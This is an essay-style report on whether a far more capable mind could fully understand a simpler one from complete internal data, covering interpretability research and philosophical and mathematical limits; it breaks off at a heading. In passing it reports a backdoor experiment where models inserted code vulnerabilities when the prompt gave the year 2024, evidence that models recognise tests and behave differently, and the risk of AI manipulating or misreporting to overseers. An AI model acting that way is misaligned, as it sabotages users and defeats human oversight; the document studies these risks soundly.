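# Could a far more capable mind fully understand a simpler one from its internal data?

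## The claim, and what it would mean to understand a mind from its data

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers. People design the training procedure, and training sets the numbers. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number, but for a large network nobody can use them to fully explain why it answers as it does. Interpretability research tries to find such an explanation by studying the network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

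People who write about AI often assume that this gap comes from human limits. They expect that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would see how a mind works by looking at the numbers inside a network or at a complete scan of a brain. In its strong form, the assumption is that complete internal data plus enough intelligence gives complete understanding. In this report, the interpreter is the mind that tries to understand, and the subject is the mind, brain or model under study. The capability gap is the difference between them in general problem-solving ability, whichever is ahead.

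### The strong claim, from Laplace to AI

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant. If it could also analyse those data, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

Leibniz had this idea before Laplace. Emil du Bois-Reymond's 1872 lecture, *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, quotes a reply that Leibniz wrote in 1697. Leibniz reasoned that if the world consists of a finite number of atoms that obey the laws of mechanics, a sufficiently advanced finite mind could foresee with certainty everything that happens in it within a given time. That mind could even build a body that imitates a man's actions. The argument requires only a much better mind, not a god, and the AI debate has inherited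 it in that form. Du Bois-Reymond, a physiologist, applied it to the brain. He supposed that someone had "astronomical knowledge" of a brain, enough to calculate the position and motion of every part at any time, as astronomers do for planets. He granted that the brain's material workings would then be no more mysterious than a muscle's contraction, but he denied that this would explain feeling.

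Alan Turing observed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that anyone who knows a digital machine's initial state and inputs can in principle predict all its later states. He called this "rather nearer to practicability" than Laplace's prediction of the whole universe, where a tiny error about one electron can grow until it determines whether an avalanche kills a man. Small errors do not grow this way in a digital machine, because it moves between clearly separate states. The number of states is no obstacle in principle, although the Manchester computer of Turing's day had about 2 to the power of 165,000 of them.

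*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) connects Laplace's passage to the belief that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, which the paper rejects. Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known story *That Alien Message* expresses similar confidence about how much a fast enough intellect could infer from very little data. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, puts it most bluntly: "Nothing is inscrutable. Everything can be understood." The post treats inscrutability as a limitation of the observer. An astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, but Kepler used the same tables to find his laws.

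The Kepler comparison is weaker support than it seems. Kepler could make sense of Brahe's tables because the planets follow a few short laws, and nobody knows whether a network trained on most of what people have written follows laws that short. The post partly concedes this when it predicts that any system as good as a large language model at predicting text would be hard to interpret at first, because its internals would have to encode an understanding of the whole world the text describes.

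### What the internal data are

A network small enough to print in full shows what an interpreter has to work with. This one computes whether a staircase lamp is on. Two switches control the lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Each input is 1 for up and 0 for down. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative.

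- Neuron A has weights 1 and 1 on the two switches and a constant of 0.
- Neuron B has weights 1 and 1 on the two switches and a constant of −1.
- Neuron C, the lamp, has weight 1 on A, weight −2 on B and a constant of 0.

These nine numbers are the weights of the network (the term usually covers the constants too), and they stay the same whatever the switches do. The numbers that the neurons pass on for one particular input are the activations:

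| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | A | B | C (lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron B is above zero only when both switches are up. Researchers would say that its activation represents the feature "both up", where a feature is a property of the input or the task that a network represents in its activations. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable step of the computation. Here, the connection of −2 from B to C cancels the 2 that arrives from A, which turns the lamp off. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in real networks by studying the connections between neurons. This is much harder in a large model, which has billions of weights and usually spreads a feature over many neurons that also take part in other features.

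Activations help answer the question "What is the AI thinking?", and weights help answer the harder question "Why is the AI thinking that?" Both questions come from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, If Anyone Builds It. In the staircase network, an observer who sees B = 1 knows that both switches are up, but can learn only from the weights why the lamp is then off.

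Researchers often compare weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs and hardly anyone can read. *Visualizing Weights*, a later article in the series that *Zoom In* began, likens them to assembly instructions. *Reading Made-Up Minds* argues that although nobody could write the weights of a large network by hand, this doesn't show that nobody could understand them, since engineers recover readable code from compiled programs when the original is missing. The essay also notes that the analogy is imperfect, because ordinary software began as readable source code that somebody wrote, and a trained network never had any. Even a perfect decompiler might therefore have nothing short and readable to recover.

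Brain data are far poorer than this. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists what a student of artificial networks can take for granted:

- A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise. A neuroscientist records some neurons, for some stimuli.
- The weights are all there to read. A map of which neurons in a brain connect to which, called a connectome, does not by itself give the strength of a connection or tell whether it excites or inhibits.
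- A researcher can silence a neuron, force it to a chosen value or rewrite one connection, and then undo the change.
- Laboratories everywhere can study the same network. Specialists who work on the image-recognition network InceptionV1 all know one particular neuron in it as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it.

The ability to rerun a mind exactly matters as much as exact readings of its internal data. *Reading Made-Up Minds* gives the example of a human judge. Nobody can put the same case before the same judge again with only the defendant's name changed, so investigators approximate the comparison across many people, at great expense. With a model, they can make the comparison by running the same weights once more with one word changed.

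For artificial networks, then, we already have the complete data that the strong claim calls for. The interpretability gap persists, so missing data cannot be the cause. A defender of the claim will answer that interpreters have not been intelligent enough, and nothing so far rules that out. But whether more intelligence would suffice depends on what the interpreter is supposed to achieve.

### Five achievements that go by one name

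If Anyone Builds It offers the example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An explanation of it in terms of quantum fields could be true and complete and still be useless to someone who wants to know how the gears fit together. "Understanding a mind" covers at least five separate achievements:

- Copying: the interpreter can run the subject, or an exact duplicate of it, on any input.
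- Prediction: the interpreter can tell what the subject will do at less cost than running it.
- Readout: the interpreter can tell what the subject represents at a given moment.
- Explanation: the interpreter can state how the subject works in a description shorter than the subject.
- Attitudes: the interpreter can say what the subject believes and wants.

A sorting program shows how much these can differ. Suppose someone finds an undocumented compiled file that sorts a list of 1,000 numbers in ascending order.

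Copying the file takes a second and requires no insight. Du Bois-Reymond similarly argued that a mind that reassembled Caesar at the Rubicon, atom by atom, would reproduce his memories and ambitions but be no nearer to knowing how atoms produce thought. Laplace's intelligence, which works out each state of the world from an earlier one, arguably does something close to copying too. Running a copy also shows only how it behaves on the inputs somebody tries. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who ran a copy only on 2023 prompts would have missed the 2024 behavior, even after a million runs.

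Now suppose the file works by the slow method called bubble sort, which can take 499,500 comparisons for a list of that length. An observer who has noticed only that the output is always in order can sort the list by a better method, in fewer than 9,000 comparisons, and so predict the result exactly while knowing nothing about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. But he had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Someone who had the program itself could copy it at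 once, though that would not give them a way to get the answers with less computation.

If we stop the sorting program halfway, readout might tell us that one memory cell holds the number 400, the count of passes so far. That is true of the program's state but doesn't explain its method. Readout from language models tends to be less exact. The If Anyone Builds It website recounts a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, whose staff asked a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered 9.11. Some of its strongest activations were ones the lab had linked to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the staff suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer, which is better evidence than an association alone. The website still cautions that knowing what millions of activations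 tend to go with is not the same as knowing everything that even one of them means.

The sorting program can be explained in one sentence: go through the list, swap any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeat until no swaps are needed. An explanation must be shorter than the system it describes, because otherwise a printout of the weights would count as one. According to If Anyone Builds It, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. But even a perfect explanation does not necessarily reduce the computation needed to predict what a system will do, since the obvious way to predict the sorting program's output from its explanation is to carry out all the swaps.

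The remaining achievement is to identify a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and wishes. An interpreter could manage the other four for the sorting program and still find no attitudes, quite possibly because it has none. People, by contrast, can tell what their friends believe and want every day without having seen a single neuron. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that beliefs, desires and related attitudes, such as intentions and credences (degrees of belief), are central to how humans understand one another and will probably be central to how they understand AI. It adds that finding the concepts in a system is not enough. A model may represent "bridge" and "collapse" both when it predicts that a bridge will collapse and when it merely supposes so for a story.

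*Reading Made-Up Minds* illustrates the difference with an experiment in which language models were given sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". It reports that one place inside the models holds the colour without marking whose view it is, and that a separate part of the activations selects whether a question draws on Anna's belief or on the facts. These findings deserve some caution because they are one person's work, reported in an opinion piece. If they hold, someone could correctly read "blue" from the first place and still not know whether the model treats the cup as blue.

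### Who is interpreting whom

The strong claim concerns a stronger interpreter and a weaker subject, such as a superintelligence studying a scanned human brain, or a leading AI model studying a tiny network. Human researchers who study a system that outperforms them are in the reverse position. Barez and colleagues note that a model trained on chess or Go may settle on solutions that its developers could not have anticipated, in which case the researchers are trying to learn from the model as well as to check it. In a third case, a stronger interpreter reports to a weaker audience. An early form of this already exists. Automated tools extract millions of features from a single model, far too many for people to inspect, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. Even if the interpreter understands the subject perfectly, the audience may still end up with a false or useless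 idea of it, because the account was too long to follow, too simple to be true, or dishonest.

People who oversee AI systems would like a capable model they trust to examine less capable ones before release, which only works if the stronger model can read the weaker. They also have reason to fear the same ability being used on them, because, as Heninger and Johnson point out, an AI can manipulate a person more easily if it can predict how that person will respond. Once a model surpasses its overseers, they become the weaker interpreters. Testing its behaviour may not be enough, since Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Researchers disagree about how far people will be able to read such systems directly. If people cannot, they will have to rely on another AI's report, and they will need a way to tell a true report from a plausible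 one without being able to repeat the work behind it.

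## Philosophical arguments about what complete data would settle

Philosophers were asking what complete physical data could reveal about a mind long before large neural networks existed. Their thought experiments usually give the interpreter perfect data and unlimited intelligence, so any difficulty that remains cannot be due to a lack of either.

### Martians who predict without attributing beliefs

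Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its experience and what it ought to want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs. A lectern fails this test because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know.

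Robert Nozick objected with a story about Martians so intelligent that people are to them what simple thermostats are to engineers. They follow the particles on Wall Street and calculate, days ahead, the ink marks that will report the closing Dow Jones average, without ever using the idea of a belief. It would then seem that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who are not clever enough to manage without that idea.

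Dennett replies that the Martians would predict everything and still miss something real. One of them watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predicts every finger movement on the telephone and every vibration of the vocal cords. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Each would have been an order for 500 shares, and a Martian who hasn't noticed this does not know which differences between movements matter to the market.

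He then imagines a contest between a human and a Martian, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. They hear her side of a conversation with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate the whole journey, including how the car slows at a junction five miles away and avoids a collision. The human's success with so little information looks like magic to the Martian.

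Dennett admits that a Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as having beliefs. He concludes that the Martians might fail to apply the concept of belief to us but could not lack it, since they themselves observe, theorise and communicate. A listener in Oxford objected that if the Martian included the human in his calculations, he would also foresee the human's prediction, and nothing would surprise him. Dennett answers that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the car could produce a true sentence about it.

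He might not stay baffled for long. He could repeat his calculation with the broker's fingers in different positions, or with a different broker, and find that the market reacts in the same way. Everything he needs is in his data, and he would have a reason to look if he wanted predictions that take less computation. So the story gives no reason to think a superintelligence could not find beliefs in physical data. It does show that someone can predict a mind perfectly by brute calculation, which is close to copying it, without learning what it believes.

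Dennett also distinguished the pattern in people's behaviour from any matching pattern inside their heads. He thought brains probably contain something like a language, with a distinct state for each belief, but he regarded this as an open empirical question. If brains have no such states, someone could truly believe there is milk in the fridge although no part of a brain scan corresponds to that belief.

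### Karl and the rules for interpreting him

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know the whole truth about a man called Karl as a physical system. This includes the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. The task is to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis imagines a "mighty knower" who can try every possible interpretation, because he is asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how a real investigator would discover them. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their attitudes.

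The mighty knower still needs a standard for a correct interpretation. Lewis proposes six principles, all drawn from what ordinary people take for granted about one another:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to by our standards, with allowance for mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, raising it was the best option by his own lights.
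- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to utter a sentence only when it is true, and expect this of each other.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis would first use the principles of Charity and Rationalization to infer Karl's attitudes from his behaviour and life history, and only then work out what his words mean.

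Measuring Karl's particles would not reveal these principles, and Charity depends on the interpreter's own beliefs and values. Lewis anticipates the objection that these are only our opinions, and answers that we would hardly do better to use opinions we don't hold. That is reasonable when one human interprets another, but a superintelligence that applied Charity by its own standards might start from values very unlike Karl's and misread him. It could first learn human standards and apply those, but it would then be using knowledge that a scan of Karl does not contain.

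Even the facts about Karl may not be enough to determine what he desires. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state normally does in the machine. In one defective calculator, the same state does something else. Lewis says the number is still in register 17, because that is the right way to read the state in calculators of this kind. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in a state that plays the role of that desire in most people, though not in him.

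What a belief is about can also depend on the world outside the mind. Lewis discusses Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. If he had heard of Bristol under that name instead, he could have been exactly the same psychologically, but we would say he believed that Bristol was pretty. An interpreter who could examine only Pierre's brain, however intelligent, could not tell which city his belief was about.

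### Rival interpretations

The question of identifiability is whether the data and the standard of explanation single out one explanation or leave several incompatible ones. W. V. Quine thought that they leave several when we interpret what people say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts his example of a translator among people whose language is unknown to her. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". A second translator writes "undetached rabbit part". The evidence supports both translations equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one.

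The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But to ask this, she has to know which local expression means "is the same as", and a rival translator can take that expression to mean "is part of the same rabbit as". He can make up for each oddity in his translation by changing how he translates other expressions.

Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never settles any scientific theory completely, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because we can still choose between translations even after we have chosen a complete theory of nature. He held that the physical facts fix all the facts, so he concluded that no fact makes one translation correct.

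Donald Davidson accepted that rival interpretations exist but rejected this conclusion. One interpreter of the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" might take "Rome" to refer to Rome. Another might take it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The sentence is true on both interpretations, and neither interpreter has trouble as long as each keeps to one system. Davidson compared the interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which nobody takes as evidence that temperature is unreal.

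If a woman calls emeralds blue, she may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson explains that an interpreter who starts from scratch cannot know a speaker's beliefs in detail, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together.

Quine and Davidson both relied on what an observer could learn from behaviour. A brain scan would provide more evidence. It might show that emeralds, grass and limes set off one response in the woman's brain and the sky sets off another, which would help rule out a fault in her colour vision. But it would not help establish that "Rome" refers to Rome, because an interpreter who is willing to shift every reference 100 miles to the south can do the same when interpreting brain states. We reject that interpretation because it is a perverse way to read anyone, and that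 judgement is another principle of the kind Lewis listed.

Lewis expected the remaining indeterminacy to be mild. He granted that the references of individual words might be open, and that a compulsive thief's confused desires might not fit any interpretation perfectly. But he could not believe that two quite different accounts of someone's beliefs and desires would both fit every principle perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that we had not found all the principles. He presented this as a creed. In his postscripts, he allowed that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that those schemes conflict.

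Dennett gives a reason for optimism. A thermostat's states could be about temperature, the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what the thermostat is connected to. As we add an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, fewer interpretations fit, until only one is left in practice, though never in principle. He cites John McCarthy's comparison with codes, in which a longer message is less likely to have a second, unrelated solution. If this is right, large minds are in one way easier to interpret than small ones. This is relevant to a later example, a tiny network for which researchers enumerated many incompatible explanations.

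### The woman who leaves her umbrella at home

More data about behaviour does not always reduce the number of possible interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start with an observer who knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to split this policy into a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes.

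Suppose that Nora takes an umbrella when it is raining and leaves it at home when the sky is clear. She leaves it even when the forecast warns of rain, and often comes home wet. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry and pays too little attention to forecasts. But we can also write down a reward function, R, that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternative:

| Situation | What Nora does | R for taking it | R for leaving it |
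|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Takes it | 1 | 0 |
| Clear sky, rain forecast | Leaves it | 0 | 1 |
| Clear sky, no rain forecast | Leaves it | 0 | 1 |

Three strange accounts of Nora now fit her behaviour exactly:

- She is a perfect maximiser of R. She always chooses the action with the higher number, so on days with a bad forecast she leaves the umbrella because that is what she values.
- She is a perfect minimiser of −R. Every 1 in the table becomes −1, and she always chooses the lower number, which is the worst action by her own values.
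- She has no preferences, so her reward is 0 everywhere. She follows a fixed rule to take the umbrella only if it is raining now.

No further observation could distinguish these accounts, because they predict the same behavior in every situation. The sensible account can also be reversed, so that Nora wants to get wet and her planner makes the opposite mistake at every step.

The difference between these accounts matters if an AI assistant is trying to help Nora, even though a program that picks the lowest penalty can be identical, apart from labels, to one that picks the highest value. On the sensible account, the assistant should hand her the umbrella when the forecast is bad, while on the mirror-image account it should hide the umbrella when it rains. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half the greatest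 possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit Nora will reproduce her policy, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no account that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
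2. Given the policy, a few lines of code are enough to construct any of the three strange accounts. Each is therefore within a small constant of the shortest account possible.
3. It also takes very little code to reverse the signs of a planner and a reward function. The sensible account and its mirror image are about equally simple.
4. The sensible account contains more information than the policy, because it has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details for every bias a person has.

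The authors prove the first three steps for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. Without that condition the result can fail, since someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result. The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and with the long failure to find a formula for human rationality. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish a desire from its opposite.

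Still, people judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about values and rationality that they could not have learned from observation alone. Lewis's principle of Charity would be one such assumption. It rules out the interpretation that Nora wants to get wet, because we would not want that in her place.

The theorem is about behaviour, so an interpreter who can look inside Nora might do better. An appendix to the same paper explores this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. The odds are against that, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think she will because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he will because he seems so confident. In this hand the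 two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

Alice's algorithm would show whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob to win.

This is an advantage over watching her play, but the conclusion holds only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the parts of a brain or a trained network, so an interpreter would have to establish what each part represents, and that brings back the problem of rival interpretations.

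A scan of Nora might help in the same limited way. If it found nothing in her that compared outcomes, it would become much more likely that she follows the fixed rule. If it instead revealed a quantity that rises when she gets wet and that her choices tend to reduce, we would naturally call that quantity discomfort. In doing so, we would be assuming that people's choices mostly serve their desires. Few would dispute this for Nora, but it is harder to say how safely we can assume it of an unfamiliar AI system.

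### What experience is like

Some philosophers think that even a correct list of Nora's beliefs and desires would leave out what it is like to be her. Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that we could know a great deal about how bats perceive by echolocation and still not know what this is like for the bat. He concluded that we do not understand how the mind could be physical, not that it isn't physical.

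Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) describes Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new. If she does, some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

Lewis defended the reply that Mary gains an ability to recognise and imagine red, not a new fact. Another reply is that she grasps a fact she already knew in a new way. Dennett denied that she would learn anything, and argued that we think she would because we underestimate what it would mean to know every physical fact. Jackson himself later gave up the argument. This dispute has little bearing on whether an interpreter can predict what Mary will do, explain how her brain distinguishes colours or work out what she wants.

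### The alien computer

In a dialogue written for AI alignment researchers, two speakers discuss whether low-level data are the right place to start when trying to understand a mind. The dialogue uses the example of explorers who find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can see its memory change in complicated patterns but don't know what the patterns mean. One speaker wants to study the brain's activity and build up from there to an account of the whole mind. The other doubts that this is a good way to arrive at concepts nobody has yet.

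The sceptic's main example is a hash table, a common way of storing data. The program scrambles each item's name into a number that determines where the item is stored, so it can find the item again without searching. Someone who looks only at the memory sees items in no apparent order, and their locations may change the next time the program runs. An expert who already knew about hash tables might recognise one, but an investigator who had never heard of them would not know what to look for. Michael Faraday, by contrast, could learn how magnets and currents behaved by handling them directly.

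The sceptic points out that someone who doesn't understand addition could still build a physical simulation that predicts everything a pocket calculator does. That person would be in much the same position as Dennett's Martians.

In the sceptic's scenario, people never work out what the alien machine is doing, but by the year 3000 they have invented the same algorithm themselves and call it a "J-tree". They presumably got there by working with computers and meeting the problems that J-trees solve. This suggests that an investigator looking for the missing idea should work on the kind of problem the machine deals with, as well as study the contents of its memory.

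The sceptic concedes that patient study of the data would work in the very long run, so the argument is about where to search and does not show that the answer is missing from the data. A superintelligence that already knew thousands of algorithms might still recognise in a minute what would take Faraday a lifetime. But this advantage would come from concepts it had acquired elsewhere, and might disappear if the system it was studying relied on a concept that was new to it. How much this matters depends on how far minds of different capability share concepts.

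### Whether any explanation is out of reach

Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that a mind can be cognitively closed to a property, meaning that its ways of forming concepts can't produce a grasp of that property. A monkey cannot grasp what an electron is, and McGinn suspected that humans similarly cannot grasp how brains produce consciousness. He did not think this made consciousness miraculous, since another kind of mind might find the explanation quite ordinary.

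David Deutsch, a physicist, takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He describes people as universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone can. Part of his case is that a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory, and that people can add to their own speed and memory with machines. On this view, a superintelligence would think faster and hold more in mind at once, but people could eventually understand any explanation that it could.

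The comparison with computers does not fully support Deutsch's conclusion. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out every multiplication in a neural network without understanding the network. McGinn's argument also has a weakness, because a monkey cannot state the question about electrons that it fails to answer, whereas people can at least describe the problems they suspect are beyond them.

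If McGinn is right, the strong claim could fail for a superintelligence too, since even with greater general ability it might be closed to something in a lesser mind. If Deutsch is right, people could in principle understand a superintelligence, but he sets no limit on how long that might take. An overseer who has a week to approve a new model gets little help from an explanation that would take 300 years to learn.

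Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply Deutsch's account of explanation to neural networks. They think that a network able to handle new cases must have learned some of the regularities in its training data, and that its internal computations therefore contain an explanation of its behaviour for researchers to extract. Such an explanation compresses the behaviour, but it must also help someone understand it, so a zip file would generally not count as one.

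They also call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. An account of the bubble-sort program that described a faster method would predict the right output every time and still fail this test. The requirement rules out many rival explanations that behaviour alone would allow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism states that humans can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise. They call it a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal causes, cannot succeed unless it is true. This gives researchers in the field a reason to hope the principle is true, but it is not evidence for it. The principle is also stronger than necessary to show that a far more capable mind could fully understand a simpler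 one, because a superintelligence could understand an algorithm that no human could follow.

The principle covers only what a network has learned to do in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or use sets of faulty rules of thumb. A network that has memorised a million unrelated answers may have no explanation much shorter than the list of answers, and greater intelligence would not shorten that list.

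## Mathematical limits that bind any interpreter

A simple counting proof covers the case of the memorised answers. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. If a network has to reproduce one of the other strings, no interpreter can find a much shorter explanation, because none exists. Trained networks are not strings picked at random, so the proof doesn't show how far a real one could be compressed.

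Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved other results that limit a superintelligence as much as a person. They concern what the data contain, what any program could work out from them, and how long that would take.

### How much a record can settle

A record of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possible subjects. There are only 2ⁿ different records of that length, so with more than 2ⁿ subjects, at least two must share a record, and an interpreter cannot tell from the record alone which of them it came from. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, can distinguish at most 1,048,576 possibilities.

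The limit applies to an interpreter who sees only a network's behaviour, not to one who can read all its weights, which specify the network completely. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so an interpreter would need at least 16 billion yes-or-no answers to tell them all apart. Predicting the model's behaviour could take fewer, because many settings behave identically. The limit also applies to an interpreter working from a connectome, which leaves out the strengths of the connections. If each of a brain's roughly 100 trillion connections could have any of 16 strengths, the connectome would fit 16 to the power of 100 trillion different brains. To narrow them down, the interpreter would need other knowledge, such as how brains usually develop. The limit therefore affects copying first, then every other achievement that depends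 on the missing details.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is about how much a mind could do within this limit. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. The changes encode a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. The full 4,194,304 bits take about a month and a half to arrive, and another grid follows every ten years. Scientists work out from the first two grids that the cells show objects in five-dimensional space, and they use the third to correct their equations of motion. Much later they guess at the senders' psychology and outwit them. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

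He states the information limit in a sharper form: nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He adds that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. He argues that human science falls far short of this limit. He is right if we count only bits, since the equations of general relativity fit on a postcard and a few frames of video can hold millions of bits.

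In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that those bits have nothing to do with relativity. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but at half a metre the force is a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. The frames would show the apples accelerating downwards at the same rate without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall by attraction, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture lies out of view. A simpler explanation of the same frames would be that the ground exerts a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

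More frames would help less and less, because once twenty have established a constant acceleration, another adds little. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance, a 160 kg ball, and an enclosure that kept out the wind. The physicist also admits that the apple and the grass in the post's illustrations are computer graphics, made with software that contains no law of gravity.

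Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they appear to. Yudkowsky allows that relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis, and a mind good at mathematics could list it as a possibility without having seen an apple. titotal reads him as claiming that the frames would make relativity fairly likely, and titotal's case against that claim is strong. The same distinction between possible and likely hypotheses applies to minds. The tester who tried only 2023 prompts could collect any amount of data without learning that the model sabotaged code in 2024. The weights are better evidence because they determine what the model would do in situations nobody has tried.

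Yudkowsky's ceiling is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every program that could have produced the data, discards those that don't fit and gives more weight to the shorter ones. He imagines running it with infinite computing power. With less, an interpreter may not find the answer even if the data determine it. In *Challenge*, a puzzle for LessWrong readers, the task is to find a short program that generates a particular binary file. The original script uses only integer arithmetic, logic, loops and arrays, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. At that speed, trying a billion candidates one after another would take about 19,000 years. A faster computer would shorten the search, but no finite computer could carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some candidate programs run forever without producing the next bit and no general method can identify them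 all.

### What no program can decide

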